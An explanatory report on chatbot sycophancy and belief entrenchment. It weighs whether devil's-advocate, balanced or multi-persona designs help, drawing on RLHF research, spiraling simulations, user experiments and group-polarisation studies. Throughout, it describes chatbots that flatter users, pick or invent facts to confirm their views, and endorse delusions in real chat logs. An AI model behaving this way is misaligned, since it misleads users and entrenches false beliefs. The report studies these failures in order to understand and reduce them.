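# Does Disagreement Built into Chatbots Curb Belief Entrenchment?

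## What belief entrenchment is and what forms disagreement can take

Belief entrenchment occurs when a belief becomes more extreme, more certain or harder to revise without new evidence that warrants the change. Psychologists first studied it in groups of people who already agreed with one another. Chatbots are a new setting for it, because many people now think questions through with a single AI system that tends to agree with them. According to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), ChatGPT had a billion weekly users by 2026, and people were consulting such systems about money, medicine, jobs and the law.

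In an invented example, several shops on Dana's high street have closed, and she suspects the bus lane that opened in the spring. When she tells a chatbot, it replies that her suspicion makes sense, since a bus lane takes away parking and small shops depend on customers who stop on impulse. Dana adds that two shopkeepers have complained to her. The chatbot calls this valuable first-hand evidence and offers to draft a letter to the council. Ten minutes later she is much surer that the bus lane is to blame, but she hasn't learned how many shops closed before the spring, what happened to rents, or whether streets without a bus lane lost shops too.

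### How to tell that a belief has hardened

Suppose a survey asks Dana how much she agrees that the bus lane is the main cause of the closures, and then how sure she is of that answer, both on a scale from 0 to 100. Her attitude extremity is the distance between her first answer and the midpoint, 50, and her certainty is her second answer.

Before the conversation, Dana gives 70 for agreement and 40 for certainty. Afterwards she gives 70 and 75. Her extremity is 20 points both times, but her certainty has nearly doubled, so a researcher who asked only about agreement would conclude that the chatbot had no effect. Dana could instead have moved to 90 on agreement and stayed at 40 on certainty, in which case her view would have become more extreme without her becoming more certain of it.

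Extremity can also rise when a chatbot that argues back changes someone's mind. If Dana went from 70 to 20, she would have switched sides, but her extremity would have risen from 20 to 30. A study therefore needs to report which way people moved as well as how far from the middle they ended up.

People can differ in how certain they are of an attitude without differing significantly in the attitude itself. In *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion*, Blankenship, Machacek and Standefer (2023) had 241 students who favoured drug testing for welfare recipients read the same three arguments against it. The researchers told half the students that these were the strongest arguments available and the other half that they were the weakest. A computer then told some of the students, falsely, that they had refuted the arguments very well. Within that group, students who thought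 the arguments were strong rated their certainty at 7.0 on a nine-point scale, against 6.1 for those who thought they were weak. Their attitudes did not differ significantly. So a counterargument doesn't necessarily make people less certain, and those who believe they have refuted a strong one can end up more certain than those who believe they have refuted a weak one.

Measuring resistance to later evidence takes an extra step. After the conversation, someone shows Dana a council record showing that most of the closures came before the bus lane opened. The record might have moved her from 70 to 45 if she had seen it before the conversation, but now it moves her only to 65. Her belief has become harder to revise, which neither of her survey answers could have revealed. Dana can't see the record for the first time twice, so in practice researchers compare groups of people. *Beyond the Monolithic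 Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) uses "belief entrenchment" mainly to mean this resistance to later evidence.

There is a more formal way to separate entrenchment from learning. Someone who responds only to evidence cannot predict which way the next piece of evidence will push them. If they could, they should have moved already. Across many beliefs, then, the starting point should not predict the change. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test by fitting a straight line:

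change in belief = β₁ × starting belief + β₀ + error

Here beliefs are probabilities between 0 and 1. If β₁ is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise most, a pattern He and colleagues call entrenchment. They tested the reasoning of language models, not people, and found positive slopes across many models and subjects. Where the right answers were available, more entrenchment went with less accuracy. The logic should carry over to people. Dana growing surer would be weak evidence of entrenchment, since she may have had good reason, but it would be stronger evidence if many people reliably drifted towards whatever they already thought.

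Dana's scores don't show whether the bus lane closed the shops, and they would be the same if the council's records proved her right. Judging accuracy requires a known answer. Judging calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right, requires many known answers. If Dana is well calibrated, about three-quarters of the claims she is 75% sure of will be true. Much of the research on entrenchment concerns political attitudes, such as support for gun control, which can't be checked against a known answer. These experiments can show that people became more certain, but not that they became less accurate.

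### Sycophancy and where it comes from

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or validate the user beyond what the evidence supports. If the bus lane really did drive the shops out, a chatbot that agreed with Dana on good evidence would simply be correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts agreement as sycophantic only where the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance. Flattery is related but separate, since a chatbot could praise Dana's civic spirit effusively and still tell her that the bus lane wasn't to blame. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating chatbots, distinguishes uncritical agreement from obsequiousness and excitement. Of these, uncritical agreement bears most directly on entrenchment. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*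 (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots' judgements of users' actions with people's and found that the chatbots affirmed the users about 50% more often.

The usual explanation for chatbots' tendency to agree with users is their training. A language model first learns from a large body of text and then from example answers. Developers then often show people pairs of answers and ask which they prefer. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people pick the answer that sides with them a little too often, the reward model scores agreement higher and the chatbot learns to agree more. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, under light training of this kind, agreement with false claims grows when agreeing answers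 receive a higher average reward than correcting ones. Training has little to amplify if the starting model almost never endorses the false claim.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the changes together had probably weakened the main signal holding sycophancy in check. The small group of users who tried the update before launch had liked it, but OpenAI withdrew it within days of its release.

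User approval is probably not the only cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward, and preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. These were small models, so the result may not hold for large commercial ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined human choices between answers in three large datasets. People chose the more agreeable answer only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, and the gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Placing a user profile before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points.

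These findings are compatible with the mathematical result, which is only that training amplifies an existing tendency to agree. But they suggest that a chatbot would still be fairly agreeable if its developer stopped rewarding approval, which is one reason to consider building in disagreement.

### Forms of built-in disagreement

The most direct form of disagreement comes from an opposing chatbot, which is instructed to challenge whatever view the user expresses. It might tell Dana that high streets were losing shops long before there were bus lanes, and that bus passengers buy things too. Users may not know that the chatbot has been instructed to disagree with them. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an opposing chatbot, an agreeing one and a balanced one to prepare people for a discussion with another person.

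Users who turn on a labelled devil's advocate mode, as Dana would, do know to expect disagreement. A devil's advocate is a person or chatbot assigned to argue against a view, whatever their own opinion. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) proposes such a chatbot for group decisions but warns that too many challenges can wear people out and turn them against the system. Microsoft offered a looser version in Real Talk, a mode of its Copilot assistant that could disagree with the user but didn't have to. The company had discontinued it by March 2026. Microsoft told Windows Latest, as reported in *Microsoft drops Copilot's Real Talk* (2026), that the mode was an experiment and that its lessons would go into Copilot more broadly.

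A balanced answer gives Dana the arguments for and against in one reply, without taking a side. Somebody has to decide what the two sides are and how much space each deserves, which is fairly easy for a bus lane but much harder when nearly all the evidence supports one side.

A chatbot can also divide the disagreement among several personas. Ghosh and colleagues sketch a screen on which a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher answer the same question in parallel. In *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (2025), the personas argue with each other as well as with the user. One challenges starting assumptions, another rebuts conclusions, and another looks for fallacies. The same underlying model typically produces all the voices. Ghosh and colleagues caution that personas which differ only in tone may reinforce the user's bias. Dana, for example, would hear four characters blame the bus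 lane and might mistake that for a consensus.

The chatbot can also ask Dana to argue against her own view: "Suppose the bus lane had nothing to do with it. What else would explain the closures?" This is a consider-the-opposite instruction, which asks someone how the contrary conclusion could be true. The chatbot supplies no counterargument, so any that Dana comes up with is her own.

Actual designs often combine these forms of disagreement. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) describes a prototype called CONSIDER that argues from values opposed to the user's and asks reflective questions. The prototype tries to identify whether the two sides disagree about facts or about which values come first. *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) suggests a much lighter approach, in which the chatbot could ask whether the user would like to see opposing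 views and the user could decline.

### Why the comparison group matters

Imagine an experiment that randomly assigns people like Dana to an agreeing or an opposing chatbot. Both groups start with an average extremity of 20. The agreeing group ends at 25 and the opposing group at 20. Suppose a neutral control group, which talks with a chatbot about something unrelated, also ends at 20. Then the agreeing chatbot produced the entire 5-point gap, and the opposing one had no effect on average extremity. Without the control group, the gap could be misread as showing that the opposing chatbot made people 5 points less extreme.

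Comparing only the opposing group's scores before and after doesn't solve this, because people who give an unusually extreme answer once tend to give a milder one when asked again, even without a chatbot. A neutral control group drifts in the same way, so a researcher can subtract the drift. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) included such a group in its research on political attitudes. Its members chatted about owning dogs and cats, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions* (Hedrih, 2026).

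A three-week experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, shows why the choice of comparison group matters. People who discussed personal problems with an agreeing chatbot felt more certain of their views than people whose chatbot challenged them, but not significantly more certain than people who talked with what the researchers call a neutral AI. That AI discussed the same sort of problem impartially, so in this report's terms it is a balanced chatbot, not a neutral control. Without this third group, a reader might well have concluded that agreement had inflated people's certainty.

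The right comparison depends on the question. A neutral control shows the overall effect of discussing the topic with a given chatbot. A balanced chatbot isolates the effect of one-sidedness. Song and colleagues used one as their baseline, but without a neutral control they could not tell how the balanced conversation itself affected people. Conlon and Schwardmann gave one group no chat, and they point out that comparing a sycophantic AI with an anti-sycophantic one does not show the effect of using AI rather than deciding without it. For a company deciding whether to add a disagreement mode, the relevant comparison is with the default chatbot its customers would otherwise use.

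### Four views of what should work

Group polarisation is the tendency of discussion to move a group further in the direction its members already leaned. Research on it suggests that people become more entrenched when they hear only their own side, so a chatbot that presents the other side should prevent this. A second view is that hearing the other side isn't enough, and that people hold a belief less firmly when they have to work out for themselves how it could be wrong. A third view, held by sceptics about role-play, is that people will dismiss a devil's advocate because they know the objection was assigned, and will take seriously only authentic dissent, which comes from someone who holds the opposing view. A fourth view is that seeing good evidence on both sides matters more than being opposed, though biased assimilation, the habit of judging evidence as stronger when it supports what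 one already believes, could weaken even the effect of good evidence.

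## Whether one-person chatbot conversations entrench beliefs

All four views rest on the assumption that talking a question through with a chatbot tends to entrench beliefs. If ordinary chatbots don't do that, a devil's advocate mode has little to counter and could lead people to abandon correct beliefs. The case for concern is based on a mathematical model, the chat logs of people who became deluded, and experiments in which a chatbot took the user's side. Experiments with ordinary chatbots give less reason for concern.

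### How agreement can feed on itself

In early 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) recount his case in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* and note that the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 similar cases. To test whether bad reasoning explains such cases, Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who updates her beliefs perfectly using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

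Their model can describe Dana's conversation about the bus lane. Suppose that the bus lane did not in fact cause the closures, and that Dana starts out undecided, at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. Dana states a view. She chooses it at random in proportion to her belief, so if she is 70% sure that the bus lane is to blame, she blames it in 70% of such rounds.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
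3. The chatbot tells her one thing. An impartial chatbot picks one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic one gives whatever answer will most strengthen the view she has just stated, and invents it if necessary.
4. Dana updates her belief as though the chatbot had picked impartially.

For example, the two facts might be that a bakery's takings fell after the spring and that a street without a bus lane lost just as many shops. If Dana has just blamed the bus lane, the sycophantic chatbot could mention the fall in the bakery's takings.

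The chatbot's level of sycophancy is the share of rounds in which it answers sycophantically; in the rest, it is impartial. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at every level from 0 to 100%, in steps of ten points. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

It doesn't take many one-sided rounds for Dana to become 99% sure, wrongly, that the bus lane is to blame. A fact that points to the bus lane is 1.5 times as likely to turn up if the bus lane is to blame as if it isn't (3/5 divided by 2/5), so each one multiplies her odds by 1.5. One such fact takes her from 50% to 60%, a second to 69%, and a fourth to 84%. To be 99% sure, she needs odds of 99 to 1. Since 1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130, she passes that level once she has heard twelve more facts for the bus lane explanation than against it.

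Spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. The rate rose with sycophancy and reached one half when the chatbot was sycophantic in every round, because it then confirmed whichever view the user expressed first. Even 10% sycophancy produced significantly more spirals than 0%. Chandra and colleagues also tried a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's view. It caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic one at every level, so the spirals came partly from the feedback between user and chatbot, not just from false information.

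### When the chatbot tells only the truth

In a simulation by Chandra and colleagues, spirals became rarer when a sycophantic chatbot could report only facts, though it could still choose which ones. Spirals still increased with sycophancy, and the increase was again significant at 10% sycophancy.

Some arithmetic, which Chandra and colleagues do not give but which follows from their settings, shows why. Take a chatbot that is factual and sycophantic in every round. If Dana states the true view, the chatbot can support it unless both facts point the wrong way, so she hears a fact on the side of the truth with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. If she states the false view, she hears such a fact only when both point towards the truth, with probability 0.6² = 0.36. Writing p for her belief in the truth gives:

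chance of hearing truth-side evidence = 0.84p + 0.36(1 − p) = 0.36 + 0.48p

This drops below one half when p is below about 0.29. Hearing three more misleading facts than accurate ones would take Dana from 50% to 23%. From there, the next fact is more likely to mislead her further than to correct her, even though every fact she hears is true.

The table extends the calculation to other chatbots. It shows the chance that the next thing the user hears favours the truth, assuming the chatbot follows the same strategy in every round.

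| User's belief in the truth | Impartial | Sycophantic, free to invent | Sycophantic, true facts only | Opposing, true facts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 10% | 41% | 79% |
| 30% | 60% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 60% | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 90% | 79% | 41% |

The last column applies Chandra and colleagues' settings to an opposing chatbot, which they didn't simulate. Such a chatbot would correct a badly mistaken user faster than an impartial one would. It would also keep her from becoming sure of the truth, because once her belief in it passes about 71%, the next fact is more likely to mislead her than not. Only the impartial chatbot favours the truth whatever she believes. These results all assume she thinks the chatbot is impartial, which someone who had switched on a devil's advocate mode presumably wouldn't.

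Real chatbots are sycophantic in only some rounds. Chandra and colleagues cite measured rates of 50% to 70% for leading models as a rough guide. By the same arithmetic, the tipping point is a belief of about 0.20 for a factual chatbot that is sycophantic 70% of the time, and about 0.08 for one at 50%. Below roughly 42% there is no tipping point, and the user tends to drift towards the truth, though more slowly than with an impartial chatbot. A run of bad luck can still lead her to the wrong conclusion.

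A second remedy is to warn people about sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues gave the user full knowledge of how a sycophantic chatbot works and let her estimate its sycophancy as she went along. Spirals became much rarer. When the chatbot could invent facts, spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot at sycophancy levels from 10% to 50%, but they declined from 60% upwards, where the flattery was easy to spot. When it could report only true facts, spirals were significantly more common from 20% upwards. Selective truth misled the informed user more than invention did, probably because she found it harder to detect.

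The model shows that spirals don't require bad reasoning, but it can't show how common they are. Chandra and colleagues say the settings were "fixed arbitrarily," but report that the overall pattern doesn't depend strongly on them. The rate of spiraling does depend a good deal on the user's starting belief. Someone who begins 99% sure that she is not trapped in a false universe would need 23 net misleading facts, not twelve, to become 99% sure that she is. The simulated user also has nobody else to talk to, whereas Dana could check the chatbot's claims by counting the empty shops on a street without a bus lane.

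Chat logs offer some evidence that the feedback happens outside simulations. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, a 2026 analysis of conversations between chatbots and users with delusions, a statistical model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted significantly better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. Chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes 19 users, about half of whom developed pseudoscientific theories on subjects such as faster-than-light travel. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, but sycophancy and delusions also appeared in those with its successor, GPT-5. These people came to researchers' attention because something had gone wrong, so their logs don't measure how often this happens to ordinary users.

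### What happens when a chatbot takes your side

Most people who consult a chatbot about a quarrel are in no danger of delusion, but they may come away too sure that they were right. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, and found that on average they affirmed users 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these posters had, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

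Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute like those on the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Afterwards, everyone rated how far they were in the right on a seven-point scale. Those who had received agreement rated themselves about 2.0 points higher in the first experiment, 1.5 in the second and 1.0 in the third. They were also less willing to apologise or try to put things right. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

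Whether a reply sounded warm and human or flat and machine-like made no significant difference to how right people felt, as long as it took the same side. Nor did it matter whether participants believed a person or an AI had written the reply. Making a chatbot sound colder is therefore unlikely to reduce entrenchment, and a chatbot could probably challenge people just as effectively in a friendly tone.

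The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral control, so criticism may have produced most of the difference. Cheng and colleagues say that a neutral reply is hard to construct because people often read one as quiet approval. Still, the agreeing chatbot in the third experiment endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do. The difference is therefore a fair estimate of what would change if people took their quarrels to a critical chatbot instead of an ordinary one, but it can't show that the ordinary one made them surer than they were before.

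### How people's questions narrow what they hear

In the model, the user's statements steer the chatbot towards one-sided evidence. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, found something similar in an early experiment on chatbots that answer from a collection of documents. They asked 115 people to research universal health care, student debt or federal funding for sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. Some used a conventional search engine and the rest asked GPT-4. Both systems drew on the same 47 documents per topic, with roughly equal numbers for and against the proposal.

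Sharma and colleagues took the percentage of each person's queries that favoured their existing view and subtracted the percentage that went against it. The difference averaged 1.5 percentage points with the search engine and 15 to 16 with the chatbot. People wrote to the chatbot in longer, more opinionated sentences, and one person asked it for the arguments in favour of sanctuary cities.

This did not entrench their attitudes in the short run. Attitudes shifted no more with the chatbot than with the search engine, and the essays people wrote afterwards were equally one-sided in both groups. But the groups differed when they read two new articles, one on each side. On a five-point scale, chatbot users agreed with the article on their own side 1.8 to 1.9 points more than with the opposing one, compared with 0.8 points for search engine users. That looks like the start of biased assimilation,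 but each group had only a few dozen people.

A second experiment, with 223 people, compared this balanced chatbot with an agreeing one and an opposing one. The surplus of one-sided questions was 43 points with the agreeing chatbot, compared with 16 with the balanced one. The agreeing chatbot also moved attitudes about a quarter of a point further on a six-point scale in the direction people already leaned, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

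The opposing chatbot had little effect. People still asked a 12-point surplus of one-sided questions, and neither their attitudes nor their ratings of the new articles differed significantly from those in the balanced group. Their essays did become more even, with sentences on their own side outnumbering those on the other by 16 percentage points instead of 35, a difference of borderline significance. So people picked up opposing arguments well enough to write them down, but there was no sign that the arguments had weakened their views. With about 75 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

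### The case that ordinary chatbots moderate opinion

Some analysts expect chatbots to make beliefs less entrenched. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes the writer Dan Williams, who calls language models "a technocratising force". Williams argues that social media gave more influence to the public's own beliefs and biases, and that chatbots give it back to experts. The main analysis behind this view is John Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, March 2026). Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) reproduces its historical argument that the printing press and TikTok let many more people be heard, while radio and television favoured elites and experts. Burn-Murdoch groups chatbots with radio and television.

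Burn-Murdoch tested four families of chatbot on questions about policy and social beliefs. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, nudged users towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left. All four moved hardliners on the left and right away from the extremes, even when the chatbot had information about the user's politics.

But Burn-Murdoch had language models play the users, as the technologist James Rosen-Birch explains in UnHerd (2026), and then calculated each one's final opinion as 80% of its starting position plus 20% of the chatbot's answer. On a scale from 0 to 100, a hardliner at 95 who receives an answer at 60 ends up at 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88. The formula guarantees that users move towards the chatbot, so the analysis measured where the chatbots' answers lay. Rosen-Birch adds that the study Burn-Murdoch cited for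 the 20% was of chatbots instructed to persuade. He also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy, which seems unfair, since Burn-Murdoch reports that the result holds after accounting for it.

A second study with simulated users seems to contradict the first. *AI Pandering* (2026) examined ChatGPT and Grok on immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, most strongly when the simulated user was extreme, and they expressed different degrees of confidence in identical facts. Both findings could be true. A chatbot that would normally answer at 50 might answer at 70 when it talks to a hardliner at 95, which is closer to the user's view but still more moderate. Simulations can't settle whether a real hardliner would then soften or just feel vindicated.

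*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) studied this question with 4,088 people in the United States. Its benchmark was the deliberative poll, in which randomly chosen citizens study balanced briefings, discuss an issue in small groups and question experts, and are surveyed before and after. The study took 65 proposals from past polls, on climate, taxes, benefits, voting and chatbot behaviour. Three-quarters of participants discussed some of these proposals with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, for about ten minutes on average. The rest chatted about travel, as a neutral control.

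Average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as in the earlier polls, but not among people who had chatted about travel. That fits the idea that chatbots move people towards better-informed views, but opinions did not converge. In the deliberative polls, the spread of opinion had narrowed and the gap between Democrats and Republicans had shrunk by 0.31 points on an 11-point scale. After the chatbot conversations, the partisan gap was essentially unchanged and the spread had widened by about 0.1 points, although the difference from the travel group was not significant (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as one possible reason but did not test it.

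The best evidence that ordinary chatbots can moderate people comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, who studied decisions instead of political opinions. About 1,500 people each faced ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing in a fund or estimating a tax bill. They first said which way they leaned, then decided either without help or after talking to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for two and a half to four minutes. If the chatbot entrenched people, those who leaned in opposite directions should have ended up further apart than they did without it.

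The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. It still brought the two sides 0.22 standard deviations closer together, about a fifth of the gap between them without a chatbot. The point estimates showed convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks. Divergence was even marginally significant in only one task, which was about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had predicted that the sides would move apart.

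People's certainty that the right choice was on the side they first favoured also did not diverge. They became more confident that they had made the best decision, but on tasks with a correct answer they also became more accurate, so some of that confidence was justified. People who used a version of the chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic did not converge, but they did not move apart either.

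Conlon and Schwardmann think a sycophantic chatbot can bring people's views closer together because users learn something from it and allow for its bias. About four in ten of the considerations raised by the ordinary chatbot went against the user, and views converged more where that share was higher. So a factual chatbot can moderate people's views without opposing them, but it does need to keep mentioning the other side. The results also don't depend on an unusually restrained model. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including some in use in September 2026. All of them favoured the user's leaning, but nearly three-quarters did so less than the chatbot in the experiment, and this tendency had shown no upward trend since 2024.

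None of this rules out the spirals that Chandra and colleagues modeled. An average over 1,500 people wouldn't reveal an effect that occurs in one person in a thousand, and Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. A spiral also has little time to develop in a three-minute chat about a tax bill.

The evidence for entrenchment and the reassuring evidence come from different kinds of conversation. Entrenchment appears when a chatbot sides with someone in a personal conflict, when researchers instruct it to agree, and in long conversations that people with delusions had, mostly with GPT-4o. The reassuring results come from short conversations with ordinary models about economic decisions and policy proposals. On heated political issues, Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models, as Conlon and Schwardmann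 note. At least one possible exception outside politics is a rule-finding puzzle in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, where an ordinary chatbot may have strengthened people's tendency to seek confirmation. The case for building in disagreement is therefore stronger for personal conflicts and beliefs that someone returns to repeatedly than for chatbot questions in general.

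## The view that mixing opinions prevents extremity: evidence from group discussion

The idea that a chatbot should supply the missing side comes from research on groups of people, and its best-known advocate is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Deliberative Trouble?*, Sunstein (2000) argued that when people who lean the same way talk mainly to one another, they predictably move further in that direction. He wanted institutions to keep such groups in contact with people who think differently, but he also saw some value in like-minded groups, because mixed groups tend to give the least weight to low-status members.

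The argument is strong partly because it doesn't require anyone to reason badly. It is sensible to change your mind when you hear a good argument, but if nearly all the arguments you hear favour one side, you will drift towards that side however sensible you are. Researchers have also seen this pattern in several countries, including the United States, France, Germany and New Zealand, and on questions ranging from feminism to the guilt of defendants. If one-sided discussion causes the drift, adding the other side should prevent it. A person with an agreeing chatbot closely resembles a like-minded group of two, so adding the other side should work there too.

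### How researchers found the effect

The first evidence came from James Stoner, a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who in 1961 asked groups of management students how much risk was acceptable in a series of decisions, such as the lowest acceptable odds that a company would stay financially sound. After discussion, 12 of the 13 groups favoured more risk than their members had on average beforehand, and the members' private opinions shifted too. Other questions, such as whether to get married or whether to board a plane with severe abdominal pain, reliably made groups more cautious. According to Sunstein, the direction of the shift depended on which way the group already leaned. Groups that started near the middle of the scale moved little or not at all.

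Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni (1969) extended the finding from risk to attitudes. Their participants in France became more critical of the United States after discussing American economic aid. David Myers and George Bishop (1970) grouped people by their level of racial prejudice before they talked. After the discussion, the prejudiced groups were more prejudiced and the unprejudiced groups were less so.

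"Group polarisation" is a slightly misleading name for this effect, because the group's members move in the same direction and usually become more alike, rather than splitting into two camps. Two groups that lean in opposite directions will move apart, though, even if they started close together. The effect is more than conformity, because if all the members simply moved to their group's average, the average would stay where it was.

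### Why like-minded talk pushes people further

One explanation is that a like-minded group draws on a one-sided pool of arguments. Suppose there are ten arguments about Dana's bus lane, five that blame it for the shop closures and five that don't. Everyone gives each argument they know the same weight and forms a belief on a scale from 0 to 100:

belief = 50 + 10 × (arguments blaming the bus lane − arguments against)

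Dana knows three arguments for blaming the bus lane and one against, so she starts at 50 + 10 × (3 − 1) = 70. Two of her neighbours also start at 70. All three know the same argument against and two of the same arguments for, but each also knows a third argument for that the others haven't heard. After they share what they know, each has five arguments for and one against, so all three move to 50 + 10 × (5 − 1) = 90.

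Now suppose some doubters join them. Each starts at 30, with three arguments against blaming the bus lane and one familiar argument for it, the reverse of Dana's mix.

| Who takes part | Arguments for blame | Arguments against | Average belief before | Everyone's belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana and two like-minded neighbours | 5 | 1 | 70 | 90 |
| The same three and one doubter | 5 | 3 | 60 | 70 |
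| The same three and three doubters | 5 | 5 | 50 | 50 |

In the group with one doubter, Dana stays at 70. But the doubter moves from 30 to 70, so the group as a whole still moves further towards blaming the bus lane. Only the evenly divided group ends up in the middle.

Sunstein accepts that mixed groups also polarise as long as their members lean one way overall, and that a few dissenters won't prevent it. The largest test in *Deliberative Trouble?* is a study of mock juries deciding on punitive damages, with about 3,000 people in 500 groups. The size of the shift depended on the middle juror's starting view, not on how widely the jurors' views were spread. Awards are an unusual case because arguments for a larger sum seem to have a built-in advantage when the defendant is a company. Still, the study suggests that a chatbot that adds one objection to a page of agreement may do little to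 curb entrenchment.

A second explanation is social comparison. People like to see themselves, and be seen, as suitably bold or committed to the cause. They can't tell what counts as bold until they hear from the others, and those who find they are less bold then take stronger positions. In one experiment, people who learned one another's positions without discussing them shifted about half as far as people who had a discussion. Sunstein points out that this doesn't prove social comparison caused the shift, because other people's positions are also evidence about what is right.

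Agreement can also make people more confident. Someone alone with an opinion may state it cautiously for fear of seeming extreme, then drop the caution after learning that others share it. Sunstein thinks this plausible but knew of no direct test. He cites Chip Heath and Rich Gonzalez, who found that talking with others made people more confident in their decisions without improving the decisions. Something similar happened to Dana, who became more certain during her first conversation with the chatbot without becoming more knowledgeable.

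Daniel Isenberg reviewed the experiments in 1986 and concluded that arguments and social comparison both contribute to polarisation, with arguments usually having the larger effect. People polarise more when they think of themselves as members of a group, such as Republicans, than as individuals, and they are less likely to shift their views when the person urging the change seems unfriendly.

### Boulder and Colorado Springs

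*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports a Colorado experiment on how group discussion affects political opinions. The 63 participants came from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. They met in small groups with others from their own city to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants recorded their opinions privately before the discussion, tried to agree on a verdict as a group, and then recorded their opinions privately again.

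Liberals became more liberal on all three issues and conservatives more conservative. The gap between the two cities grew significantly, and opinions within each group became significantly less varied. The answers people gave anonymously after the discussion had also become more extreme, which suggests they weren't only trying to please the group.

Nor can the shift be a by-product of asking people twice, since that tends to make extreme answers milder.

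But Schkade and colleagues had no mixed groups, so the study can't show that mixing would have prevented the shift. The groups also had no briefing, discussion rules or moderator, any of which might have made a difference. Like-minded groups can also moderate their members. In the experiment described in *Deliberation and Polarization*, 216 people in like-minded or mixed groups divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Discussion consistently moved their decisions towards a fair split. A shared idea of fairness may have moderated even the like-minded groups.

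### What happens when groups are mixed

Some early experiments tested balanced groups. In one, researchers put three people committed to one extreme together with three committed to the other, and discussion moved them towards the centre. According to Sunstein, evenly divided groups moderated most on obscure facts, such as how far below sea level the town of Sodom lay, and least on well-known public questions, such as whether capital punishment is justified. Matters of taste fell in between. This pattern fits the argument-pool explanation, because most people have already heard the main arguments about capital punishment.

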